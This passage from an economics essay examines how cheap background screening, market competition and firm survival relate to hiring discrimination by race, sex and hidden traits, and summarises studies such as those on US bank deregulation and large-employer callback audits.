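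These mistakes make screening more expensive and less useful. At $4 a check, the cost per hire rises from $60 to $76 because the employer has to replace the people the check wrongly flagged. About 2 percent of the people it hires still have the trait. For the owner with a d of $2,000, screening now spares $154 per hire instead of $200. The threshold rises from $600 to $985.

An employer with a d of $800 would therefore stop screening if it knew the error rates. An employer that assumes the reports are accurate will keep buying them even though, by its own standards, they aren't worth the money.

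The problem is worse for rare traits. Low prices make it possible to look for them, but a check with these error rates is a poor way to find them. If 1 percent of applicants have the trait, 86 percent of the people flagged do not, and the threshold rises from $909 to $4,411.

Workers without the trait suffer less from false flags if employers use different checks. If two checks err independently, both wrongly flag only one such worker in 400. But if both employers buy their check from the same vendor, a worker it wrongly flags may lose both jobs.

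When a check wrongly flags people who lack the trait, it also adds workers to the rejected pool whom even a prejudiced employer would be glad to hire. If rejected workers earn less than others, such an employer could profit by searching other employers' rejections for these people.

### Applicants who conform or hide

Applicants can delete posts, leave a union or stop using cannabis more easily than they can change their race. If half of the people with such a trait give it up, its share falls from 10 percent of applicants to 5 percent, and the cost of screening falls from $60 to about $31 per hire. If everyone gives it up, the employer pays $4 for a check and rejects nobody. A tolerant rival would then have no rejected workers to hire and almost no cost advantage.

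Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, studied a general version of this problem. In their model, an authority, which may be a government or a company, wants as little dissent as possible but finds punishment costly. Each person has a level of dissent δ that they would like to express and a boldness β, which measures how much they care about expressing it. Suppose the authority observes everything, tolerates no dissent and imposes the same punishment ψ for any amount. A person then keeps quiet if:

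ψ > βδ

If the punishment is severe enough to satisfy this condition for everybody, nobody dissents, so the authority never punishes anyone. An employer's exclusion cost works like the cost of punishment in this model, because the employer pays it only if the threat of rejection fails.

The comparison is weaker when employers act separately. A single warehouse can threaten an applicant only with the loss of a job there, which matters little if the warehouse next door pays the same. The threat becomes serious when many employers screen for the same thing. Suppose screening would add three weeks to the job search of an applicant who posts about politics, and each week without work costs the applicant $1,000. An applicant who values posting at less than $3,000 will stop.

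Daymude and colleagues also simulated 100,000 people responding to an authority that starts with moderate policies and adjusts them by trial and error. In one run, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing almost everyone would have required too many resources. It then gradually reduced its tolerance while increasing surveillance and punishment, and the people with the most to say gave up a little at a time. Whether and how quickly an authority suppressed dissent depended heavily on how willing people were to endure punishment at the start. Similarly, applicants who refuse to hide a trait keep the exclusion cost high and may discourage employers from screening for it.

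Conformity also makes screening less worthwhile, since there are fewer people left to find. With a $200 check, the owner with a d of $2,000 stops screening once the trait's share falls below about 17 percent. With a $4 check, the owner continues until it falls below 0.3 percent. A sizable minority can therefore live as they like without being screened only when detection is expensive.

If the threat works, studies of wages and hiring will not reveal the harm. The applicant who stopped posting about politics gets the job at the usual wage, so there may be no wage gap or contact gap to measure. But the applicant has lost the freedom to post, which they valued at up to $3,000. Someone who gives up a religious practice or leaves a union may lose far more.

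Hiding is different from conforming, because people who hide a trait still have it. They may keep a second account under another name, or talk about politics only in person. If they succeed, the employer rejects fewer people and hires some of those it wanted to avoid. The legal scholar Richard Posner argued in *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978) that the steps people take to conceal information are a loss to society. He also argued that if all conversations were public, people would speak more guardedly and communicate less well. Employers would then learn less from listening, so they might not gain much information to offset the loss.

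Screening can also enforce a prejudice that the employer does not share. In *Digital Dystopia*, Tirole (2021) shows that combining information about political or religious attitudes with information about good conduct makes people care about behavior they would otherwise ignore. An employer that wants reliable workers might buy a single score that covers both reliability and politics. Applicants would then have to watch what they say about politics, even if the employer has no interest in it. Tirole finds that such scores control people most effectively in a politically docile society with weak social ties.

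### How other models of costly information differ

Economists have studied costly information about applicants mainly as a source of statistical discrimination. In these models, the employer can see which group an applicant belongs to but has to pay to learn how good the applicant is. In one of them, from *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022), a firm interviews a worker only if the expected benefit is greater than the cost, which is nearly the same rule as in the illustration above. But that interview can help a worker from a distrusted group, whereas a check for a disliked trait can only give the employer a reason to reject someone.

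Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2013), in *Attention Discrimination*, developed the best-known model of this kind. An employer sees an applicant's name, infers the applicant's ethnic group and then decides how carefully to read the résumé. The employer's estimate of the applicant's quality is:

(1 − a) × group average + a × what the résumé shows

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the employer's attention. Attention is most useful when it could change the decision. In what Bartoš and colleagues call a cherry-picking market, where most applicants are rejected, employers look more closely at the group they think is better. In a lemon-dropping market, where most applicants succeed, employers look more closely at the group with the worse reputation because they are looking for reasons to reject people.

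Suppose that in a cherry-picking market, a good worker is worth $1,000 to an employer and a bad one costs it $1,000. The employer believes that 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B are good. Without reading any résumés, it would reject everyone. Reading one is worth $400 on average for group A and $200 for group B. If reading a résumé costs $300, the employer reads only group A's and misses every good worker in group B. If it costs $100, the employer reads them all and hires the good workers from both groups. Cheaper information reduces discrimination in this example but increases it in the model of hidden traits.

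Bartoš and colleagues tested their theory in the Czech Republic by sending applications under different names and recording what the recipients read. Employers invited 13 percent of applicants with majority-sounding names to an interview, 8 percent of those with Roma-sounding names and 5 percent of those with Asian-sounding names. They were least likely to open the résumés of applicants with Asian-sounding names. Landlords, who accept most applicants, did the opposite, opening the personal websites of 41 percent of minority applicants and 33 percent of majority applicants. The published version, *Attention discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2016), reported that employers in a second country also read résumés less when they had minority names.

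Fewer than half of the landlords opened an applicant's website, although it took only one click. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, found something similar in an online hiring experiment. They paid evaluators to judge whether candidates had done well on a test and offered up to five pieces of evidence about each candidate for 5 cents apiece. The evaluators bought none in nearly a quarter of cases and typically bought two, although the best strategy was always to buy at least three. Those whose first impressions were most biased by group comparisons were the least likely to buy any. If employers treat background reports the same way, fewer will screen than the threshold formula predicts. But the evaluators were trying to be accurate, and an employer who wants to avoid a certain kind of person may be more eager to screen.

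Cheaper information does not always reduce statistical discrimination either. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) models an employer who promotes one of two workers, who decide beforehand how hard to work at becoming productive. If information is nearly free, the employer can tell who is better, and both workers make the effort. If it is very expensive, the employer learns little, and neither worker makes the effort. At costs in between, the employer may favor one worker and look mainly for signs that the other is clearly better. The favored worker then makes the effort and the other does not, which justifies the employer's favoritism. In one numerical example, the favored worker gets the promotion 74 percent of the time when the two are equally productive.

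In Echenique and Li's model, making information cheaper can therefore create discrimination if the information was very expensive to begin with, and remove it if the price falls close to zero. If employers instead dislike a hidden trait, the number who discriminate is highest when the price is close to zero. Employers who can learn about people's work for free have no reason to judge them by their group, whereas free information about private lives lets employers distinguish groups they previously could not tell apart.

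Withholding information has the opposite effects. *Ban The Box?* (2022) points out that employers can discriminate against a group only if they can observe or infer who belongs to it, whether their motive is taste, statistical reasoning or unconscious bias. It finds that hiding this information can still make people better or worse off. *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination* (Strahilevitz, 2007) argues that employers who lack relevant facts about an applicant often rely more on group stereotypes. This objection is weaker when the hidden fact is irrelevant to the job. For example, knowing how an applicant votes would not help an employer predict how well the applicant will load trucks.

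## What happened when markets became more competitive

The best evidence on how much discrimination competition removes comes from natural experiments, events that made some markets more competitive but left similar ones unchanged, for reasons unrelated to whom employers wanted to hire. The main ones occurred when restrictions on American banks were lifted and when several countries opened to foreign trade. The studies of these events all concern race or sex, because the wage surveys researchers use record those traits but not what workers post online or do on weekends.

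### Banks with few rivals

Economists, starting with Becker, first compared industries. If monopoly profits let employers afford to discriminate, women and Black workers should do worse in industries that a few firms dominate. *Racial Discrimination and Competition* (Levine, Levkov and Rubinstein, 2008) describes the results of these comparisons as mixed. Industries also differ in skill requirements, unions and working conditions, any of which could hide a link between market power and discrimination or create a false one.

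Ashenfelter and Hannan (1986), in *Sex Discrimination and Product Market Competition*, reduced this problem by comparing banks only with other banks. They used data from Pennsylvania and New Jersey, where some banks had many local rivals and others had few. Women held a smaller share of bank jobs in the more concentrated markets. Women's share of jobs is a closer measure of hiring than pay, which is the main focus of most later research. But the study compares places rather than following them over time, and a town with few banks may differ from a city in other ways, such as how many women are looking for office work.

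### Male bankers lose their premium

Until the 1970s, only twelve states let banks open branches freely throughout the state. Over the next 25 years, the other states lifted their restrictions, and their banks faced new competitors. In *The Division of Spoils*, Black and Strahan (2001) studied how this affected wages. For states that had deregulated, they subtracted the change in other workers' pay from the change in bank employees' pay, then compared the result with the same calculation for states that had not deregulated.

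Relative to the comparison groups, men's pay in banking fell by about 12 percent after deregulation and women's by 3 percent. The comparison was necessary because bank pay was rising anyway. Sandra Black's *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (1999) reports that it averaged about $30,000 a year in 1976 and $40,000 in 1996, after adjusting for inflation. Someone who looked only at bank pay before and after deregulation might have concluded that deregulation raised it.

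Suppose a man at a bank earned $20 an hour and a woman earned $15. After deregulation he earns $17.60 and she earns $14.55. The gap shrinks from $5 to $3.05 only because his pay falls more than hers.

The gap closes differently in Becker's model, where tolerant firms compete for the cheaper group and raise its wages. Black and Strahan argue that regulation had given banks extra profits, which they shared mainly with their male employees, so men had more to lose when competition reduced those profits. The pattern resembles Goldberg's favoritism more than an aversion to women, since the banks seem to have overpaid men rather than paid women less than they could earn elsewhere.

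Women did gain managerial jobs at banks. Their share of these jobs rose by about 4 percentage points, or a tenth of its average level. Sandra Black suggests that banks under pressure to cut costs could no longer afford to keep women in jobs below their abilities. Relative pay also changed within occupations, so women's move into management doesn't fully explain the change.

The main difficulty is that men may have received more of the profits for reasons other than prejudice. If they bargained harder or had better offers from other employers, their pay would also have fallen more than women's when profits shrank. Black and Strahan ruled out a simpler explanation, a collapse in demand for bank workers, by showing that banking's share of employment did not fall significantly after deregulation.

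Trucking raises the same difficulty. The federal government largely deregulated the industry in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and Levine and colleagues cite two studies that found Black truckers' relative wages then rose. But Williams (2015), in *Firm-level determinants of wages and productivity*, cites Nancy Rose's estimate that the truckers' union had captured between 65 and 76 percent of the industry's extra profits. If white drivers held most of the union jobs, Black drivers could have gained on them simply because the union lost its power to keep wages high. Trucking is also harder to study than banking because the whole country deregulated at about the same time, so there were no still-regulated states for comparison.

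### New firms and the racial wage gap

Bank deregulation also affected employers outside banking. Banks that had to compete charged less for loans and became better at judging borrowers, which made it easier to start a business. *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America* (Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov, 2014) used deregulation to test whether the racial wage gap narrows when new firms enter, as Becker's theory implies.

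The researchers compared the hourly wages of Black and white men with similar education and experience, before and after each state deregulated. To measure each state's prejudice before deregulation, they used the 1970 census to calculate the expected number of marriages between Black and white people, given the state's population and people's ages and education. They treated having fewer such marriages than expected as a sign of prejudice and divided the states into a more prejudiced half and a less prejudiced half.

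In the more prejudiced half of the states, Black men initially earned 21 percent less than similar white men. Five years after deregulation, their relative pay had risen by about 7.5 percentage points, closing roughly a third of the gap. In the less prejudiced half, the gain was about 1.4 points, too small and imprecise to distinguish from zero. New businesses became more common in both halves, so the difference can't be explained by new firms appearing only in the more prejudiced states.

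The contrast is weaker in some versions of the analysis. When Levine and colleagues analyzed all the states together, the effect in the less prejudiced states was about half as large as in the more prejudiced ones, instead of close to zero. When they extended the data to 2006, the five-year gains were 6.3 points in the more prejudiced states and 2.8 points in the less prejudiced ones, although the smaller figure was still imprecise. Their measure of prejudice is also rough, since its correlation with white people's survey answers about race is only between 0.31 and 0.36.

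They then estimated how much of the gain came from new firms. In the more prejudiced states, a 10 percent rise in the rate at which people formed new companies raised Black men's relative wages by about 2.5 percent. Deregulation increased that rate by more than 20 percent within five years, enough to raise relative wages by 4 to 5 percent. New firms therefore seem to account for more than half, but not all, of the gain.

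Levine and colleagues tested several other explanations. The size of the wage gap did not predict when a state would deregulate. Black men's wages rose relative to those of white men in the same industry and occupation, so the result does not depend on Black men moving into better-paid work. Black men's working hours also rose in the more prejudiced states, which suggests that employers wanted more of their labor.

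It is harder to tell which kind of competition raised Black men's wages. A new firm competes with existing firms for workers as well as customers, and cheaper loans let existing firms expand too. Wages could have risen because employers needed more staff, even if no prejudiced firm lost money or closed. The study therefore gives good evidence that making it easier to start and expand businesses helps workers who face prejudice, but much weaker evidence that competition for customers punishes the employers who reject them.

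### Competition from imports

In manufacturing, the new competition came from abroad. Black and Brainerd (2004), in *Importing Equality?*, compared changes in the pay gap between men and women across 63 American manufacturing industries from 1976 to 1993. They called an industry concentrated if its four largest firms had at least 40 percent of sales in 1977, which included cars, computers and household appliances but not clothing or shoes. If firms in concentrated industries had extra profits to spend on favoring men, imports should have narrowed the pay gap more there than in competitive industries.

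When imports rose by 10 percentage points as a share of domestic shipments, the pay gap in concentrated industries shrank by about 6.6 points relative to the gap in competitive ones. About 3.9 points of this came from the gap shrinking in concentrated industries, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The other 2.7 points came from the gap widening in competitive industries.

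Black and Brainerd attribute that widening to a separate effect of trade. Imports lowered the wages of less-skilled workers, and women were more likely than men to be in that group. They used the competitive industries to estimate this effect, then subtracted it from the results for the concentrated ones. This works only if imports hurt less-skilled women equally in both groups of industries, but a clothing factory may employ women in very different jobs from a car plant. The result changed little when they accounted for the decline of unions, and they found no sign that changes in education or computer use explained it. They could not check whether women's work experience had changed differently in the two groups of industries, because the surveys did not record it.

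Black and Brainerd estimated that import pressure on concentrated industries accounted for about 3.4 points of a 14-point fall in the manufacturing pay gap between men and women. Other changes, including the general effect of imports, widened the gap. Women's share of managerial jobs rose in the concentrated industries exposed to imports, but the evidence that their share of all jobs rose is weak. The estimated effect on nonwhite men's pay was in the same direction as the effect on women's but was not statistically significant. Black and Brainerd doubted that trade had much effect on the pay gap in the whole economy, because manufacturing employed only about 15 percent of American workers.

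Brazil had a sharper shock to competition when its government cut import tariffs heavily between 1990 and 1995. In *Competition and the racial wage gap*, Hirata and Soares (2020) compared local labor markets by what their workers produced before the cuts. Regions whose goods lost more tariff protection faced more new competition. Between 1991 and 2000, the wage gap between Black and white workers with similar characteristics fell more in those regions. A tariff cut of average size was associated with an 18 percent reduction in the gap, so a gap of 20 percent would have fallen to about 16 percent.

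In an earlier version of the study, Hirata and Soares (2016) found that both the initial gap and its decline were larger in regions with more employment in concentrated industries, as the theory predicts. They also found that changes in how the market rewarded education and other productive traits did not explain the decline. The main threat to their conclusion is that heavily protected regions may have changed for other reasons during a turbulent decade. Even if tariff cuts caused the decline, the gap may have narrowed because white workers in protected industries lost a wage premium, as male bankers did.

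### Where competition did not help

Competition from trade had the opposite effect in Taiwan and South Korea. In *International Trade and Gender Wage Discrimination*, Berik, Rodgers and Zveglich (2004) separated concentrated industries from competitive ones, much as Black and Brainerd did. They found that greater competition from trade in concentrated industries was associated with more wage discrimination against women. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Trade Promote Gender Wage Equity?*, gives the period as 1980 to 1999.

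Their proposed explanation is that trade weakens women's bargaining power. A firm that has to cut costs can stop overpaying the workers it favors, or it can cut the pay of the workers least able to resist or leave. American banks seem to have done more of the first. In Taiwan and South Korea, firms may have done more of the second, cutting women's pay because women had fewer good alternatives. As in the other trade studies, the measure of discrimination is the part of the pay gap that workers' recorded characteristics do not explain, so changes in women's jobs or experience in these industries could also have affected that measure.

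A different problem appears when competition reaches only part of the economy. Two Federal Reserve papers examine how American bank deregulation affected industries outside finance. In *The Intangible Gender Gap*, Avenancio-León and Shen (2021) sorted these industries by the size of the pay gap between men and women from 1976 to 1980. After deregulation, women's relative pay rose by 5 percent in the quarter of industries with the smallest gaps but did not change in the quarter with the largest.

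The researchers attribute this to the assets the industries owned. Industries with small pay gaps tended to have more buildings and machinery, which they could offer banks as security for loans. When credit became easier to get, they borrowed more and hired more people. Industries with large pay gaps relied more on assets such as research, which banks are less willing to lend against, and their borrowing did not change. If the researchers are right, women's pay rose because of a lending boom, which might have raised it even without more competition between sellers. The same objection could apply to the study of Black men's wages, though a lending boom doesn't easily explain why those gains were concentrated in the more prejudiced states.

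In response to the change in pay, women became more likely to work in the industries with small gaps, which paid less overall, and men became more likely to work in the better-paid industries with large gaps. This sorting left men and women more segregated by industry, but Avenancio-León and Shen calculate that the overall pay gap still fell, because women's gains within industries outweighed the effect of the sorting. A later version of the paper, *Self-reinforcing Glass Ceilings* (Avenancio-León, Piccolo and Shen, 2024), also reports that attitudes toward working women worsened after deregulation, especially among men and among people with children. Its interpretation is that people saw fewer women in the best-paid industries and concluded that women were less suited to them.

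If this is right, competition can affect prejudice itself, which Becker's model takes as given. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because many things besides banking law changed how Americans thought about working women. The claim about sorting is easier to accept, and it resembles Arrow's result that competition can improve a group's wages while leaving it segregated.

### What wage gaps reveal about hiring

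All these studies except Ashenfelter and Hannan's rely mainly on wages, but the warehouse owner who buys a background report is deciding whom to hire. A wage gap can change without any change in whom employers reject.

Researchers usually measure discrimination as the pay difference that remains after they account for education, age and experience. That remainder also includes any differences in skill that the surveys miss. Levine and colleagues note that other economists could explain much of the gap between Black and white workers using scores on tests of cognitive skill, although discrimination may itself have affected the scores. Studying changes in the gap avoids some of this problem, because unmeasured skills can't explain why the gap narrows after deregulation if those skills stay the same. But the skills of the people in work, or what employers pay for those skills, may change at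 the same time.

Surveys also record wages only for people who have jobs. Suppose ten workers from group B have jobs, eight at $25 an hour and two at $15, for an average of $23. If the two low-paid workers lose their jobs, the average rises to $25 and the gap with group A's $30 shrinks from $7 to $5, although nobody's pay has risen. This is why it matters that Black men's hours rose along with their wages in the more prejudiced states.

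Refusals to hire can contribute to a wage gap between groups when some firms pay more than others for the same work. *Exclusionary Hiring or Assortative Matching?*, a study of racial pay differences in Brazil, points out that most research in this field follows Becker in assuming that a worker faces the same market wage at every firm. Suppose a firm pays $36 an hour for work that pays $30 elsewhere, and hires only from group A. Its refusals to hire from group B help create a wage gap. If competition then forces the firm to cut its pay to $32, the gap narrows even though the firm still rejects everyone from group B.

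Wages are an even poorer guide to hiring discrimination when the trait employers dislike is hidden and rare, because rejected workers may still earn the usual wage elsewhere. The evidence on jobs is also limited, because although women gained managerial posts in banking and manufacturing, employers may have filled those posts by promoting women who already worked for them.

### How much and how fast

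Competition did not eliminate the gap in any of these cases. The racial gap narrowed most in the more prejudiced American states, where Black men still earned about 13 or 14 percent less than similar white men five years after deregulation. In Brazil, about four-fifths of the gap remained after a tariff cut of average size.

These figures may understate the share of discrimination that competition removed, because discrimination probably did not cause the whole gap. If it caused half of the 21-point gap in the more prejudiced states, the 7.5-point gain represents about 70 percent of the discriminatory part. But Charles and Guryan estimated that prejudice explains only a quarter of the racial wage gap, which would be about 5 points in those states. The gain was larger than that, so either prejudice mattered more there than in the country as a whole, or part of the gain came from something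 else, such as a general increase in demand for workers.

The adjustment was also slow. Black men's relative wages were still rising more than five years after deregulation. The effect on the number of new companies peaked about a decade after states admitted out-of-state banks, and more than two decades after they let banks branch freely within the state. Hirata and Soares measured wages five years after Brazil finished cutting its tariffs. Black and Brainerd found a clear result over 17 years but a weaker one when they divided the period into six-year stretches. They attributed the weaker result to errors in the wage data, though slow adjustment would produce the same pattern. A process that takes five years to close a third of a wage gap does little for an applicant who needs a job this year.

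Competition in these cases reduced the effects of prejudice but did not eliminate them. Even this required a large shock, the removal of a legal barrier to entry or a high tariff, which most markets do not experience in a given decade. The new American firms could also hire Black workers at lower wages. Tolerant firms may lack that advantage when few applicants have the disliked trait.

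## Whether discriminating firms earn less or fail more often

If discrimination costs an employer money, the employer should earn less, grow more slowly or close sooner than similar firms that don't discriminate. Few researchers have checked this directly, because doing so requires knowing both how a firm treated applicants and how it did afterwards.

### New York employers six years later

In 2004, researchers sent teams of three young men, one white, one Latino and one Black, to apply in person for jobs at 170 businesses in New York City. The men had equivalent résumés and similar manners. White applicants received a callback or job offer 31 percent of the time, Latino applicants 25 percent and Black applicants 15 percent. Pager, one of the researchers, later found 139 of these employers in a national business directory for 2004 and checked whether they were still listed in 2010.

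Thirty-three of the 139 employers had treated the Black applicant worse than the others. By 2010, 36 percent of these 33 employers (about 12) had gone out of business, compared with 17 percent of the other 106 (about 18). The odds of closing were therefore about 2.8 times as high for the first group. This odds ratio stayed between 2.8 and 3.3 when Pager allowed for each establishment's size, sales and industry. The result also held among retailers alone, which made up 61 percent of the sample.

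The size of the difference is very uncertain because there were so few discriminating employers. The data are compatible with an odds ratio anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. If two of the 12 employers had stayed open, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

The comparison group also includes employers who called nobody back. They make up at least 29 percent of the employers in the audit, since the three callback rates add up to 71 percent. They count as non-discriminating, although the audit provides no evidence of how they treat Black applicants. A business that is always hiring because its staff keep leaving is more likely to call someone back, which gives it more chances to show discrimination, and it may also be more likely to fail.

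Pager's main caution was that employers who discriminate may also manage badly in other ways. In interviews, employers often said they hired on a "gut feeling", and someone who chooses staff that way may choose investments that way too. She concluded that discrimination predicts failure but may not cause it. The 2008 financial crisis adds to the uncertainty. She expected it to have closed the least efficient businesses first, but acknowledged that it could also have closed well-run ones.

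The likely cost of discriminating is another reason for caution. The average establishment had about 30 employees. If hiring Black workers would have saved it $3 an hour on each employee, discriminating cost it $180,000 a year, which could easily close a shop. But suppose it hired 30 people a year and offered everyone the same wage, a quarter of its applicants were Black, and replacing a rejected applicant cost $500. Refusing every Black applicant would then cost about $5,000 a year. A loss that small is unlikely to double the risk of closing.

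### Austrian start-ups with few women

*Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2010) is a much larger study that measured discrimination less directly. It followed 29,935 Austrian firms that opened between 1978 and 2003. It counted a low share of female employees, compared with the firm's industry, as a sign of prejudice. Around the end of the study period, Austrian women earned about 12 percent less than men with similar qualifications in similar work, so an employer who insisted on men probably paid extra for them.

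The quarter of firms with the lowest share of women closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share, a large difference given that the median firm in the data had lasted 6.25 years. But firms with the highest share of women survived no longer than typical ones. Weber and Zulehner had expected the penalty to fall mainly on the most prejudiced employers, but if women were paid less than their work was worth, the firms that hired the most women should also have gained something.

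A firm with five employees can easily end up with only one woman by chance. The share of women is better evidence of the employer's preferences in a larger firm, and the link between that share and survival was indeed stronger among start-ups with at least ten employees.

Weber and Zulehner also tried to account for the possibility that bad managers both hire few women and fail. They used differences in the share of women among people taking jobs in each region and industry when a firm opened. That share should not depend on the founder's ability. The estimates were similar in size to the original ones, although the simplest version was too imprecise to be useful. This suggests that employing few women itself made firms more likely to fail, unless the places and times with few women looking for work were also bad for new firms in other ways.

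The extra cost of male labor may not be the reason, though. In *Female Hires and the Success of Start-up Firms*, Weber and Zulehner found that firms with women among their first hires lasted longer, and concluded that having both men and women in leading positions is an advantage. If that advantage explains the result, the result may not extend to an employer who rejects weekend cannabis users, since there is no obvious reason why a warehouse would work better with a mix of users and non-users.

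Some firms appear to have changed instead of closing. Among firms that survived at least five years, those that started with the fewest women increased their share of women the most. Part of this increase would happen without pressure from competitors, because a firm that starts with unusually few women tends to move toward the average as it replaces staff. The published version, *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2014), provides more direct evidence about competition, reporting that firms with few women closed faster in more competitive industries.

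### Profits in American factories

The Austrian data do not include profits, so they cannot show whether firms with few women lost money before they closed. *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, 1998) uses data on both profits and employees for 3,089 American manufacturing plants. Plants with more women should earn more if employers' prejudice held women's pay below their productivity, but not if women's pay fully reflected their productivity.

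When women's share of a plant's workforce was 10 percentage points higher, operating profit was about 1 percentage point higher as a share of sales. The difference was about 1.6 points among the quarter of plants with the largest shares of their industry's output, while the other plants showed no clear relationship. The researchers found no similar link between profits and the share of Black employees.

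This fits the idea that extra profits from market power let employers afford to discriminate, since only plants with market power seem to have given up profit by employing few women. But Hellerstein and colleagues thought the estimated effect was somewhat large to come from wage discrimination alone, so plants with more women may have had other advantages.

Plants that employed few women had lower profits, but this did not seem to put them at risk. Among plants with market power, those with more women did not grow measurably faster between 1990 and 1995 than those with fewer. Plants with fewer women were also not measurably more likely to change owners, although an unprejudiced buyer should have been able to make more money from them. Hellerstein and colleagues reported the same results in the published version.

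Five years may be too short to see such effects, and the estimates are imprecise. With the most detailed industry controls, they cannot rule out that a plant whose share of women was 10 percentage points higher grew about 4 percent more over the period. Takeovers may also be absent because owners who enjoy employing men, as in Goldberg's model, would have no reason to accept a buyer's offer.

### Contact gaps at 108 large employers

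Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran the largest experiment on individual firms, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies, nearly all of them Fortune 500 companies or brands owned by those companies. Together the 108 companies employed about 15 million people, and most have survived competition for a long time.

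Most experiments of this kind send a few applications to each of many employers, which reveals average discrimination but very little about any one firm. Kline and colleagues instead applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. The researchers assigned the names and other details at random, then recorded whether the company tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

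Companies contacted about 25 percent of applicants with white names and 23 percent of those with Black names. After small adjustments, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, so a Black applicant had to send about 9 percent more applications to get the same number of contacts. Black applicants would face the same burden if one company in twelve refused all of them and the others treated everyone alike. Lang and Lehmann calculated that explaining Black workers' longer unemployment would require employers to shut them out of a quarter of jobs, well above one in twelve.

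The gap varies widely between companies. Some of the variation in the measured gaps is due to chance, so Kline and colleagues estimated that part and removed it. The remaining standard deviation was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The differences were consistent across states and over time, which suggests that they reflect something lasting about each company.

The 20 percent of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost, so their average gap was nearly 5 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 at the other companies. The 20 percent with the smallest gaps accounted for less than 5 percent of lost contacts. Kline and colleagues also identified 23 companies that almost certainly discriminated against Black applicants, using a method expected to misidentify only about one of them. They found no evidence that any company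 favored Black applicants.

Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but some companies favored men and others favored women, so the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Companies can therefore discriminate a great deal even when the average gap is zero. The same could happen with political opinions if some employers reject conservatives and others reject progressives, although listing a political club on a résumé made no measurable difference in this experiment.

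Applicants who can tell which companies discriminate can avoid most of the harm by applying elsewhere, but those who can't will waste applications. A company's industry offers some guidance, since it explained roughly half of the variation in discrimination between companies. Gaps were especially large in car sales and servicing and in some kinds of retail. The outside hiring platform a company used explained very little of the variation.

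Racial gaps were wider in industries where more jobs involve dealing with customers, as we would expect if employers were responding to customers' prejudice. But when Kline and colleagues compared jobs within the same company, the gaps were not reliably larger for customer-facing jobs. A retailer that only wanted to please prejudiced shoppers would have little reason to reject Black applicants for its stockroom. The researchers suggest that companies in these industries may instead share recruiting habits that affect all their jobs.

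### What a correlation with profit can prove

Racial gaps were smaller at companies with higher profit per employee, which Kline and colleagues describe as consistent with Becker's theory. The gaps were not related to sales or to how employees rated the company as a workplace. They were smaller at federal contractors, which face closer legal scrutiny, and smallest at companies that appeared to centralize their hiring. The researchers measured centralization by whether calls about different jobs came from the same few phone numbers.

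The correlation with profit could arise because discrimination reduces profits. But good management could also produce it, by both raising profits and making hiring fairer. The link with centralized hiring supports this second explanation, since companies with organized personnel departments may be well organized in general. Differences between industries may also contribute, because an oil refiner earns more per employee than a restaurant chain regardless of whom they hire.

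A rough calculation suggests that the direct cost of discrimination is too small to explain much of the difference. Suppose a quarter of applicants are Black and a company has a contact gap of 5 percentage points. The gap reduces the number of people it contacts by 12 or 13 per 1,000 applications, or about 5 percent. If attracting and assessing enough people to find one qualified applicant normally costs $500, making up for the lost contacts costs about $25 per hire. A company that hires 10,000 people a year would lose $250,000 a year, which is too little to notice in a Fortune 500 company's accounts.

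The loss would be larger if the company could have paid Black workers less, or if the people it overlooked were better than those it hired. But most large companies are unlikely to set separate wages for Black and white cashiers, so their loss is mainly the cost of finding other applicants.

If rents let companies afford to discriminate, discrimination should be more common among profitable companies. Among these 108 companies, the more profitable ones discriminated less, so other influences outweighed any effect of rents, though rents may still have had some effect.

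A correlation between discrimination and profit therefore cannot show that the market punishes discrimination. It does count against the idea that rejecting Black applicants is generally profitable, since the companies that did it most did not earn the most per employee. To measure the penalty, researchers would need something that changed how a company hired without changing anything else about the company. The Austrian study comes closest, but it concerns the share of women in a firm, not whom the firm rejected.

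The penalty may also fall on shareholders rather than on the local managers who act on their own prejudice when choosing which applicants to call. Shareholders would want to stop those managers, but a loss of $25 per hire gives them little reason to investigate.

### Jobs that depend on judgment

Another large experiment measured discrimination by type of job instead of by company. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analyzed 36,880 applications they had sent to 4,969 American firms in 2016 and 2017. The fictitious applicants were all new college graduates. Overall, employers called back about 15 percent of white men. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men and 1.4 points lower for Black women.

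The callback gap between Black and white men was 5.1 points for entry-level management jobs but only 1.7 points for office and administrative jobs. White women, Black women and Hispanic men also received significantly fewer callbacks than white men for management jobs. Braun and colleagues argue that employers can discriminate more easily when they rely on their own judgment than when they can check applicants against fixed criteria.

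To test this, the researchers randomly gave some applicants extra credentials. In jobs with clearer criteria, a sales internship narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data skills together narrowed it by 3.7 points. That was enough to close the gap, although the estimates are imprecise. In jobs that depended more on judgment, the same credentials did not narrow the gap.

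The effect of the credentials is convincing because the researchers assigned them at random. The comparison between kinds of job is less convincing because it depends heavily on a few occupations. When Braun and colleagues allowed for this, the overall relationship between judgment and callback gaps was no longer statistically significant, though it became significant again when they compared occupations with similar pay and education. Kline and colleagues had found no reliable relationship between a job's tasks and its racial gap within companies. The two experiments covered different jobs, and most firms in the newer one advertised only one job, so it provides less evidence about differences between companies.

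If the pattern is real, discrimination is most common in management, even though passing over a good manager probably costs a firm more than passing over a good clerk. A simple version of Becker's theory would predict smaller gaps there. But a manager's quality is hard to judge in advance, and a firm never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done. Competition can correct a mistake only if the firm notices it or loses enough money to close.

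### Why discriminators can fail more often and remain common

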